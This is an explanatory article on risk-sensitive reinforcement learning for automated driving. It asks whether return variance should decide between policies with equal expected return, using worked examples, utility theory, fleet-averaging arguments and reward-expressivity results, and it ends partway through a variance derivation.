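# Choosing between policies with equal expected return: return variance and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning in driving

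## Two ways of driving with the same average return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as points gained for reaching the destination, one point lost for each minute on the road, and many points lost for a collision. Researchers use the method to train the part of an automated vehicle that decides when to pull out, change lane or give way. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) note in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* that most studies of this kind both train and test the agent in simulation.

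Traffic is unpredictable, so the same way of driving earns a different total reward on different trips. The standard method ranks ways of driving by their average total, but two can have the same average even if one is uneventful and the other occasionally ends in a crash. One question in risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is whether something besides the average, in particular the spread of the totals, should decide between them.

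### The standard set-up

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a car, the state might include its position and speed and those of nearby vehicles, and the actions might be to brake, hold speed or accelerate. At each time step, the agent observes the state and chooses an action, the environment moves to a random next state according to the transition probabilities, and the agent receives the reward for that transition.

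A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. One complete run, here one trip, is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first reward adds 8.1 to the return. For trips with a definite end, a designer can set $\gamma = 1$, which makes the return the sum of the rewards. The driving examples below use this setting.

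Since the next state is partly a matter of chance, $G$ is a random quantity even when the policy is fixed. Its average over all the ways an episode can go, each weighted by its probability, is the expected return, $E[G]$. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) describes maximising this expectation as the traditional aim of the field and calls it risk-neutral, which means indifferent between policies whose expected returns are equal. A risk-averse designer, by contrast, prefers the less spread out of two returns with equal means. The most common measure of spread is the return variance, the average squared distance of the return from its own mean:

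$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = E\big[(G - E[G])^2\big]$$

Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the return itself.

### Steady, fast and erratic

Suppose a designer awards 60 points for arriving and deducts 1 for every minute on the road. The steady policy takes 51 minutes on every trip, so its return is always 9, its mean is 9 and its variance is 0. (The rewards within a trip are far from constant, with a long run of deductions and then a large award. Return variance ignores this, because it concerns only how the totals differ from trip to trip.)

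The fast policy takes 50 minutes and earns 10 on 99% of its trips. On the remaining 1% it crashes, and the penalty brings the total for that trip to −90. Its mean is

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-90) = 9.9 - 0.9 = 9$$

and its variance is

$$0.99 \times (10 - 9)^2 + 0.01 \times (-90 - 9)^2 = 0.99 + 98.01 = 99.$$

Nearly all of that variance comes from the one fast trip in a hundred that ends in a crash. Over 10,000 trips, the expected total is 90,000 points under either policy, but the fast policy leads to about 100 crashes. The averages are equal because a crash scores 99 points less than a steady trip, and for every crash there are on average 99 uneventful fast trips, each of which gains one point by saving a minute.

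An agent that maximises $E[G]$ therefore has no reason to prefer either policy or to stick to one. Suppose it chooses at random before each trip, driving fast with probability $q$. The expected return is 9 for every $q$, while the variance is $99q$ and the probability of a crash is $0.01q$. If these are the best policies available, every value of $q$ is equally good under this objective, although the crash rate ranges from zero to one in a hundred trips.

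Examples in the literature often compare policies with unequal mean returns. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), for instance, describes a two-lane motorway where the fast lane has both the higher average reward and the higher variance. A risk-neutral agent therefore prefers the fast lane, while a cautious agent must accept a lower average reward to reduce variance. When the means are equal, an agent can reduce variance without lowering its expected return, so the choice is a cleaner test of whether variance matters.

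The erratic policy shows that returns can vary widely without crashes, though the steady and fast policies alone might suggest otherwise. It never crashes, but it takes a short cut that is clear half the time and jammed the other half, so it arrives after either 41.05 or 60.95 minutes, with a return of 18.95 or −0.95. The mean is again 9, and both returns are 9.95 away from it, so the variance is 99.0025, or about 99.

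| Policy | Return on a trip | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Crashes per 100 trips, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 always | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 (99%) or −90 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 9.95 | 1 |
| Steady or fast, by a fair coin | 9 (50%), 10 (49.5%) or −90 (0.5%) | 9 | 49.5 | 7.04 | 0.5 |
| Erratic | 18.95 (50%) or −0.95 (50%) | 9 | 99 | 9.95 | 0 |

A designer who saw only the means and variances of the returns could not tell which car is sometimes ten minutes late and which sometimes crashes.

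### Where the spread comes from

Some of the spread in returns comes from chance events on the road. Other drivers brake or pull out, sensors misread a distance, and a policy that assigns probabilities to its actions adds randomness when it samples from them. This kind of randomness is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues define it as the inherent randomness of an outcome, which more data cannot reduce. Their example is a junction with a blocked view, where the agent has to act before it can know whether a car will come out of the side road.

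Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's or its designer's ignorance of the true environment. Hoel and colleagues give the example of an agent that has trained only on normal traffic and then meets a speeding driver. Its estimates for that situation are based on little relevant experience, however confident they look.

The two can be present together, and the law of total variance separates them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use it in this form, where $M$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment:

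$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = E_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_M\big(E[G \mid M]\big)$$

The first term is aleatoric. It measures the spread in returns that would remain if we knew the environment, averaged over the environments we think possible. The second term is epistemic, and measures how much the expected return varies across those environments.

Suppose the designer does not know the fast policy's crash rate and thinks it equally likely to be 0% or 2%. At 0% the return is always 10, with variance 0. At 2% the mean return is 8 and the variance is 196. The aleatoric term is the average of the two variances, which is 98. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean return, which is 10 or 8 with equal chance, so this term is 1. The total is 99, the same as before, and the designer still faces a 1% chance of −90 on a single trip.

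The two cases differ over many trips. If the crash rate is known to be 1%, the average return over 1,000 independent trips has a standard deviation of about 0.31, because good and bad luck largely cancel. If the rate is either 0% or 2%, the standard deviation is about 1.05, because the fleet will have either no crashes or about twenty, and averaging over more trips does not remove the variance due to the unknown rate. The epistemic term accounts for about 1% of the variance in one trip's return but about 91% of the variance in the 1,000-trip average.

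Return variance, as researchers normally compute it, measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn the whole probability distribution of the return, not just its mean, for the environment in which the agent trained. Hoel and colleagues use the variance of this distribution to measure aleatoric uncertainty. For epistemic uncertainty, they train several neural networks on different subsets of the data and measure how much the networks' estimates of the expected return differ. The variances of 0 and 99 in the running example are also aleatoric, because their calculation treats the 1% crash rate as known.

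Researchers disagree about how much of the uncertainty in driving is randomness and how much is missing information. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) describes driving systems as "nearly deterministic" and attributes most of the uncertainty to missing information. It therefore applies risk aversion to the expected return under each possible environment, whereas most earlier work applied it to the return itself. The blocked junction seems to be only a partial counterexample, because the car in the side road is already there, at a definite place and speed, and is random only relative to what the agent can sense. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that the split often depends on the chosen class of models, since a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. The disagreement is therefore at least partly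 about what to include in the model, and not only about driving itself.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also disputed. An agent will not learn about speeding drivers from another million hours in a simulator that contains none. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) therefore distinguishes ignorance that more samples can remove from ignorance that only a different source of data can remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the aleatoric-epistemic distinction as a source of confusion and starting instead from the decision at hand and its loss. The two terms are still useful for choosing between policies, as long as one remembers that a return variance of 0 describes only the environment where it was computed, which may be a simulator with unusually orderly traffic.

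### How researchers have stated the problem

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) wrote that expected return had proved unsuitable in practice as a criterion for many applications, which need control strategies that also account for the variance of the return.

*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) describes an agent that chooses once between two investment plans. The first gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The second gains 20 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. Both have an expected return of 8 ($9 - 1$ and $14 - 6$), but their variances are 36 and 336. An investor who cannot afford to lose more than 15 has an obvious reason to take the first plan. Li and Czarnecki write that the expected-return formulation "provides no mechanism to differentiate these two actions".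 Any random mixture of the plans also has an expected return of 8.

The investor's reason is to limit losses, although minimizing variance would lead to the same choice here. Li and Czarnecki observe that two distributions can differ even when they have the same mean and variance. The returns of the fast and erratic policies are an example, since their means and variances match to the nearest whole number. For driving, Li and Czarnecki argue that doing well on average is not enough and that the risk of collision has to stay below some acceptable level.

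Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, give the example of a daily commute. Someone with an important early meeting may choose a route that is slower on average because it is unlikely to produce a huge delay, say from an overturned lorry. This commuter accepts a longer expected trip in exchange for reliability, whereas choosing the less variable of two policies with equal expected return requires no such sacrifice. Prashanth and Fu do not recommend one measure of risk over the others because, in their view, the better formulation depends on the problem and the person solving it. Li and colleagues, writing about junctions without traffic lights, raise a concern closer to the case of the fast policy, that training on the average can overlook rare, catastrophic outcomes.

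A designer can choose between the steady and the fast policy in four ways. The first is to treat them as equally good because their average returns are equal, which requires that the rewards correctly represent what matters. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) spells out this condition as a set of axioms. The second is to prefer the policy with lower return variance whenever the averages are equal. The third is to prefer the policy with better worst outcomes, measured for example by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a stated percentage of trips with the lowest returns. The fourth is to treat accidents as a constraint and limit their probability directly. This fits the view in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that risk lies in reaching unsafe states rather than in the variance of the return.

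## The view that expected return is enough

On this view the steady and fast policies are equally good, so a designer has no reason to prefer either. That sounds callous, since the fast policy crashes on one trip in a hundred. A defender would answer that if anything is wrong, it is the figure of −90 for a crash, and that a designer who dislikes the tie should correct that figure instead of adding a second criterion.

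### What a tie means if reward measures utility

The argument starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling and colleagues restate it for reinforcement learning, with the whole history of an episode as the outcome. The theorem puts four conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
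- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a toss of the same coin between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

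A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Continuity also provides a way to measure utilities. Suppose a designer assigns 10 to a 50-minute trip and 9 to a 51-minute trip. To put a crash on the same scale, she looks for the crash probability at which she would be indifferent between a certain 51-minute trip and a gamble that ends in either a 50-minute trip or a crash. If her answer is 1%, the utility $c$ of a crash must satisfy

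$$9 = 0.99 \times 10 + 0.01\,c, \qquad \text{so } c = -90.$$

If the rewards in the running example are utilities, then by scoring a crash at −90 the designer has judged that saving a minute is worth a 1% risk of a crash. She cannot also prefer the steady policy. If she would accept only a one-in-a-million risk to save a minute, she should score the crash at −999,990, which lowers the fast policy's mean return to about −9,990.

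The tie therefore depends on the exact return assigned to a crash. If that return is $c$, the fast policy's mean is $9.9 + 0.01c$, which equals 9 only when $c$ is −90. At −190 the mean is 8, and an agent that maximises expected return drives steadily without any concern for variance. The original −90 understates the harm of a crash, because it treats a crash as no worse than 99 extra minutes on the road. Much of people's discomfort with the tie probably comes from this understatement, and would go away with a more realistic value.

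However, a higher penalty creates new ties. If a crash scores −190, a policy that earns 10 on most trips and crashes on one trip in 200 has a mean of $0.995 \times 10 - 0.005 \times 190 = 9$, the same as the steady policy. It crashes half as often as the fast policy did in the original example, yet its variance is twice as large, at 199. A defender of expected return would again ask whether −190 is the right penalty. But a designer cannot always set the penalty as high as she would like, since very large crash penalties can make learning noisy.

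### Points, money and utility

All this assumes that reward measures utility, but reward points in driving are usually a designer's rough guess. *Foundations of Risk Aversion* (2016) illustrates this problem with someone who prefers an office that is certain to be 40°F to one with an even chance of being 30°F or 60°F, although the second has the higher average temperature. Whether this is risk aversion depends on whether degrees Fahrenheit are the right scale for comfort, and it is not clear which scale would be.

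Aversion to spread in points, minutes or money can be consistent with the theorem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain $900,000 with an even chance of $2,000,000. Most people would take the certain sum, partly because $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount grows. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide to appraising public projects, concludes that two projects with the same expected costs and benefits can differ in their effect on welfare if only one is uncertain.

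The same may be true of the erratic policy. If arriving ten minutes late does more harm than arriving ten minutes early does good, then returns of 18.95 and −0.95 misstate what the two trips are worth. Once the designer corrects them, the erratic policy has a lower mean utility than the steady policy, so she has accounted for the spread while still comparing only averages.

The harder case is a designer who has assigned every outcome the right value and still prefers the policy with less variable returns. *Risk aversion*, an entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, calls this pure risk aversion and distinguishes it from risk aversion in the economist's sense. According to the entry, pure risk aversion appears irrational under many assumptions, and others can exploit people who have it. The philosopher Buchak defends it, arguing that expected utility theory cannot capture some preferences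 many people have because it neglects a component of instrumental rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that anyone with pure risk aversion violates at least one of the four conditions. Bowling and colleagues note that independence was historically the suspect one and is closely connected to risk-averse objectives in reinforcement learning. The philosophical dispute is open, but it probably affects few cases in driving. Reward points are rarely calibrated utilities, so a designer who dislikes spread in them can usually appeal to the economist's reason and does not need Buchak's.

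### Averaging over a fleet

A separate reason to look only at the mean is that an operator with many cars earns close to the fleet's expected return over many trips. This reason holds even if the points are just money and the operator dislikes risk. Rabin and Bazerman (2019) give managers similar advice in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*. They regard much risk-averse behaviour in firms as an error that managers could correct by thinking of their decisions as one portfolio.

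How close it comes depends on the correlation between trips. Let $\sigma^2$ be the return variance of one trip and $\rho$ the correlation between the returns of any two trips, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total over $N$ trips consists of $N$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

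$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar G) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the fleet makes more trips. For the fast policy, with $\sigma = 9.95$, the standard deviation of the average return is as follows.

| Number of trips | Independent trips | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

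A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any pair of trips. Yet with that correlation, averaging over a million trips reduces variance no more than averaging over 100 independent ones, and trips beyond the first 10,000 reduce it almost no further. The operator expects 10,000 crashes per million trips with or without this correlation, but the standard deviation rises from about 100 if trips are independent to nearly 10,000 if they are correlated.

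Shared software could plausibly cause such a correlation, because every car would have the same flaw. The earlier example, in which the crash rate is either 0% or 2%, has almost exactly this correlation, because the correlation between two trips equals the epistemic share of the variance, which is 1/99, or about 0.0101. Over a million trips, that fleet would have either no crashes or about 20,000.

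This weakens the averaging argument for a risk-averse operator, but it gives little support for using single-trip return variance instead. That variance is 99 whether the trips are independent or correlated, so the operator can't use it to tell a fleet with predictable losses from one that might have 20,000 crashes. The operator would need to know how correlated the trips are.

Even when trips are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the fleet's *total* return only relative to the expected total. The standard deviation itself grows with the number of trips, from 9.95 points for one trip to 9,950 for a million, where the expected total is 9 million. This relative reduction is good enough for an operator whose reserves grow with the fleet, but less so for one whose reserves are fixed.

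### Sharing one risk among many people

Economists have a related argument about governments. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions*, Arrow and Lind (1970) argued that when the public bears the risk of an investment, the total cost of bearing it is insignificant, so the government should go by expected returns rather than mark down risky investments as private investors do. Their explanation, quoted by Gardner (1979) in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, is that the government spreads the risk of each investment over many people. It does not need to pool many investments, so the argument could apply to a single risky project.

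This is because the expected return someone would give up to avoid a small risk is roughly proportional to the risk's variance. Suppose someone who bore the whole risk of a fast trip would give up 5 points to avoid it. If 1,000 people share the trip's return equally, each person's share has a millionth of the variance, so each would give up about 0.000005 points. Together they would give up about 0.005 points. With $n$ people, the total is proportional to $1/n$.

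Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, give a short proof that shows where the conditions come in. Let $x$ be a person's income without the project, $r$ the person's share of the project's return, and $u$ the person's utility function. When the share is very small, the change in expected utility is approximately

$$E[u(x + r) - u(x)] \approx E[r\,u'(x)] = E[r]\,E[u'(x)],$$

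where $u'(x)$ is the extra utility from a little more income. Since $u'$ is positive, the person gains exactly when the expected share is positive, however risk-averse he or she is. The last step requires $r$ and $x$ to be independent, and the approximation requires each share to shrink towards zero as the population grows.

Foldes and Rees doubt that many real projects meet these conditions, since returns on infrastructure, for example, tend to rise and fall with national income. The OECD gives an example of the opposite relationship, in which a farmer can buy flood defences that yield a net 350 pounds in a flood year and cost 100 pounds otherwise. With a 20% chance of flood, the expected payoff is −10 pounds. But a flood also cuts the farmer's other income from 5,000 to 4,000 pounds, so the defences pay out when that income is low and reduce the variance of total income from 160,000 to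 48,400. By the OECD's calculation, a sufficiently risk-averse farmer should therefore buy them, even though the variance of their own payoff, 32,400, would be a reason not to if considered alone.

The requirement that shares shrink is also doubtful for driving. Foldes and Rees point out that it fails for projects whose scale has to grow with the population, such as an electricity grid. A national fleet of automated cars would grow similarly. If a shared software fault puts a fixed fraction of all trips at risk, a larger population brings more cars and more damage, so each taxpayer's share stays about the same.

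The most serious problem is that some losses fall on small groups. Arrow and Lind assumed that the government taxes all benefits and compensates all losses, which they acknowledged to be unrealistic. Taxpayers or policyholders can share a repair bill, but a passenger whose spine is broken in a crash bears the injury alone, however good the fleet's average outcome is.

Passengers also cannot count on their own trips averaging out. *Risk/Return, a Chimera?* (Frezal, 2016) argues that in investment, nobody receives the expected return in the short term, while the risks offset one another in the long term. Someone who takes 500 trips a year under the fast policy would have five crashes a year on average, and less than a 1% chance of having none. If one of those crashes killed the passenger, they would take no later trips that could offset it.

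These objections count against averaging and sharing as reasons to ignore risk, but not against the argument from utility, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies even to a choice made only once. A passenger whose preferences meet the theorem's four conditions should maximise expected utility even on a single trip, provided the utility assigned to a crash is the passenger's own. An operator that sets the crash penalty at its repair and legal costs leaves out most of the harm, and no rule about variance would correct that omission.

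### Whether a rewritten reward can express risk aversion

So far, the only remedy for an unwanted tie in this defence of expected return has been to change the reward. This is easy in Li and Czarnecki's investment example, where two plans both have an expected return of 8. For any loss greater than 15, they also subtract the square of the excess, so a loss of 20 scores $-20 - 5^2 = -45$. The riskier plan's expected return drops to $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 45 = 0.5$, while the safer plan's stays at 8. Li and Czarnecki expect changing the reward to be much harder in driving, where one number has to balance many conflicting aspects of a trip.

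Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of the expected sum of a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues proposed a related hypothesis in 2021, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish the two hypotheses and examine only Sutton's. Choosing between policies raises a narrower question. If a designer is risk-averse in the original points, is there another reward whose expected total ranks policies as she does?

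Whether expected return is enough depends on what the reward may take into account. Standard rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the most recent state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express, and provides efficient algorithms that decide whether such a reward exists for a given task and, if so, construct it.

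Skalse and Abate study risk aversion and require the new reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of imperfect ones therefore matters too. If the reward only had to make the desired policy optimal, a designer could always find one for a fixed deterministic policy. They prove that if two Markovian rewards on the same states order every possible trajectory in the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot apply a strictly concave utility to the return by rewriting the reward, which rules out the usual exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

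Tree-shaped environments, where each state has only one possible past, are an exception. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

However, a designer can separate different pasts in any environment by adding the reward so far to the state. Let $y$ be this running total, $r$ the next reward in the original points, and $u$ a concave utility function. At each step, the designer gives the agent $u(y + r) - u(y)$ in place of $r$. Over an undiscounted trip the intermediate terms cancel, and the new total is $u(G) - u(0)$. An agent that maximises its expectation is maximising the expected utility of the original return. (With discounting, the state also has to include the elapsed time.)

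One example is the utility function $u(G) = -e^{-0.01G}$. To express a policy's expected utility in points, we find the certain return with the same utility, which is 9 for the steady policy, 8.51 for the erratic one and 8.30 for the fast one. The new reward breaks the tie in favour of the steady policy, and also ranks the erratic policy above the fast one although their variances are equal. Under this reward, the penalty for the 51st minute on the road is 1.65 times the penalty for the first, so a reward that does not depend on the past cannot be equivalent to it.

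With an exponential utility, past reward only multiplies the utility of future reward by a positive constant, so it does not affect which action is best next. Su, Hau and colleagues, in *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, therefore obtain optimal policies that depend only on the current state when the objective is the undiscounted total reward. With discounting, some common risk-averse objectives require a policy that depends on the history or at least on the time.

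Learning with this utility can still be difficult. Granados and Pacheco, in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, report that existing policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in its parameters, have to make noisy and numerically unstable updates. A likely reason is that a few rare trips dominate every estimate when the coefficient in the exponent is large. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.01, a trip that ends in a crash and returns −90 weighs about 22,000 times as much as one that returns 10.

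Variance is a different matter. Consider one policy that always returns 8 and another that always returns 10. Each has a variance of 0, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance of 1. Now take any reward at all, including one that depends on the entire history. Its expected total under the coin toss is the average of its expected totals under the two policies. For the expected total to equal minus the variance, −1 would have to be the average of 0 and 0. In mathematical terms, variance is not linear in the return distribution. (It is linear among policies with equal means, where it differs from the average squared return only by a constant and so acts as a quadratic utility.)

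Bowling and colleagues give a small example of the behaviour that a variance penalty can produce. An agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses between actions worth 0 and 1. If it always chooses 1, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its return is always 1. With a penalty of more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy scores higher, though an agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. The equivalent in traffic is a car that drives needlessly slowly after a clear stretch of road to keep its total return near the average.

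They trace the problem to the fifth of five conditions that preferences must meet for a Markovian reward to express them. In the undiscounted case, the condition is that if two histories are equally likely and the designer has to add the same event to the start of one of them, she does not care which. With the erratic policy, adding a one-minute red light before the clear trip gives returns of 17.95 and −0.95, and adding it before the jammed trip gives 18.95 and −1.95. The mean is 8.5 either way, but the variance is 89 in the first case and 109 in the second, so a designer who dislikes variance prefers the first, which violates the condition.

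Bowling and colleagues conclude that a larger state solves the problem. It does in their example, because an agent with a memory can learn the right policy from a reward that penalises the squared distance of the total from 1. But the comparison of 8, 10 and the coin toss shows that a variance penalty also violates independence, and adding memory does not fix that. Even if each environment has a reward that makes the correct policy optimal, no reward ranks all policies correctly.

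Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, handle variance and several other risk measures by enlarging the state and adding one auxiliary variable. Variance, for example, is the smallest value of $E[(G - m)^2]$ over all numbers $m$, where $G$ is the return. For a fixed $m$, this is an ordinary expectation, which an agent can minimise if its state includes the running total of rewards. An outer search then finds the best $m$. The best $m$ depends on which returns are achievable, so a designer has to repeat the search for each new environment.

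Limits on accidents also conflict with independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained problems in general. Under independence, a designer who prefers the steady policy to the fast one must also prefer it to any mixture of the two. Suppose she allows at most one crash in 200 trips, and a version of the fast policy has a mean return of 9.5 with its usual one crash in 100. She rejects this version in favour of the steady policy. But a fair coin toss between the two meets the limit and has a mean of 9.25, so she prefers the toss to always driving steadily.

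The tie-breaking rule, which compares means first and variance only when the means are equal, violates continuity. A certain return of 10 is better than a certain 9, which is better than a certain 8, so continuity requires some gamble between 10 and 8 to be exactly as good as the certain 9. If the chance of 10 is above one half, the rule prefers the gamble because its mean is higher. At one half, the means are equal but the rule prefers the certain 9 because the gamble has a variance of 1, so no chance of 10 makes the two equally good. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no single Markovian reward can express a strict priority between two rewards unless one of them is irrelevant or they rank policies in the same or exactly opposite ways. A defender of expected return would see this as a reason to distrust the rule, since a designer who follows it lets variance settle an exact tie but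 would not give up a millionth of a point of expected return to remove any amount of variance.

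## The view that lower variance should decide between equals

A designer who takes this view maximises expected return first and uses return variance only to break ties. She therefore prefers the steady policy to the fast one. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to Mandl's *On the variance in controlled Markov chains* (1971) and Jaquette's *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (1973).

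Minimizing variance as a general objective violates the independence axiom and can reward an agent for throwing points away. Most of these problems disappear when variance is used only to choose between policies with equal expected return.

### Why it helps to fix the mean

When all the policies being compared have the same mean return $\mu$, minimising the variance of the return $G$ is the same as maximising the expected value of the quadratic utility $-(G-\mu)^2$, because $\mu$ is a known constant. Ranking these policies by variance therefore satisfies the independence axiom.

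As a utility function, $-(G-\mu)^2$ looks odd because it penalises returns above the mean. But adding a multiple of $G$ makes no difference to a comparison between policies with equal means, so a designer can use $u(G) = G - G^2/200$ instead. This function rises with $G$ up to 100 points, which is more than any trip can earn when arriving pays 60. Its expected value is

$$E[u(G)] = \mu - \frac{\mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)}{200},$$

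which is 8.595 for the steady policy and 8.1 for the fast one. A designer can therefore always want more return and still rank tied policies exactly by their variance.

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that gives up a point after a lucky start to keep its total near the average. Fixing the mean also rules out this agent's policy, because giving up the point lowers its mean below the best.

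Sobel gives an example of a further problem, which affects the search for a good policy. The usual search methods assume that if one way of continuing is at least as good as another from every state, adding the same first step to both doesn't change that. Sobel's example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a total discounted return of 2. The other gives no reward, and an agent there can either move to the first state or stay. Moving gives a certain return of 1 and staying forever gives a certain return of 0, so both have a variance of 0.

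Now suppose a coin toss first either sends the agent to the paying state or leaves it where it is. If an agent left in place would move at the next step, the variance is 1/16. If it would stay forever, the variance is 1/4, because the toss then decides between 2 and 0 instead of between 2 and 1. The same toss adds different amounts of variance because the two continuations have different means. With equal means, it would add the same amount to both. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the lack of a principle of optimality as one reason trading mean against variance is so much harder than breaking ties.

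### When all risk-averse designers agree

Variance corresponds to one particular utility function, and a designer with a different one might break the tie differently. The choice among risk-averse utility functions makes no difference, though, when one return second-order stochastically dominates the other, which means that every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility likes it at least as much.

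Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that for returns with equal means, this is equivalent to two other conditions. One is that the riskier return $Y$ has the same distribution as the safer return $X$ plus noise $Z$ that averages zero whatever value $X$ takes. The other is that we can turn the distribution of $X$ into that of $Y$, or come as close as we like, by repeatedly moving probability from the middle towards both ends without changing the mean. Economists call such a move a mean-preserving spread.

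The description in terms of noise shows how dominance and variance are related. Noise that averages zero at every value of $X$ is uncorrelated with $X$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

A dominated return therefore has the higher variance, unless the two distributions are identical. So a designer who picks the tied policy with the lowest variance never chooses one that another tied policy dominates. Since a guaranteed return dominates every other return with the same mean, every risk-averse designer would prefer the steady policy to the fast one, whatever their utility function.

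However, lower variance does not imply dominance. A wider version of the erratic policy arrives after 40 or 62 minutes with equal chance, so it returns 20 or −2. Its mean is 9 and its variance is 121, compared with 99 for the fast policy. The fast policy dominates this wider policy only if its average shortfall is no larger at any threshold. The average shortfall below $y$ is $E[\max(y-G,0)]$, which counts returns above $y$ as zero. The shortfalls for two thresholds are as follows.

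| Policy | Variance | Average shortfall below 10 | Average shortfall below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 10 (99%) or −90 (1%) | 99 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Wider erratic: 20 (50%) or −2 (50%) | 121 | 6 | 0 |

Neither policy dominates the other. A designer who mainly fears very low returns would choose the erratic policy despite its higher variance. Choosing the policy with lower variance can therefore mean choosing a car that crashes over one that is only late.

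Rothschild and Stiglitz thought their definition of risk was closer to the natural meaning of the word than variance is, but admitted that nobody can prove one definition better than another. They also quoted the economist James Tobin, who had said that critics of variance should offer a method that gives equally usable results. Dominance alone does not meet this standard, because it often leaves two policies unranked. Lecture notes from Princeton point this out, and add that second-order dominance does not simply mean lower variance. Variance ranks every pair of policies, but if neither policy dominates, the designer needs another reason to accept that ranking.

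### Finding the least variable of the best policies

In a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities, we can exactly compute the lowest-variance policy among those with the highest expected return. In *Second Order Optimality in Markov Decision Chains*, Sladký (2017) describes constructing the set of all optimal policies and then minimising variance within it.

The calculation starts from $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A policy achieves $V^*$ from every state exactly when it uses only actions for which $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$. Any other action lowers the expected return even if every later action is optimal, so we delete it.

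Next we need the variance of the policies that remain. Let $r$ be the next reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\sigma^2(s)$ the variance of the return from $s$ onwards. Once the agent knows $r$ and $s'$, the expected value of its return is $r + \gamma V^*(s')$, and the variance of its return is $\gamma^2\sigma^2(s')$, because multiplying a random quantity by $\gamma$ multiplies its variance by $\gamma^2$. The law of total variance then gives

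$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big(r + \gamma V^*(s')\big) + \gamma^2 E\big[\sigma^2(s')\big].$$

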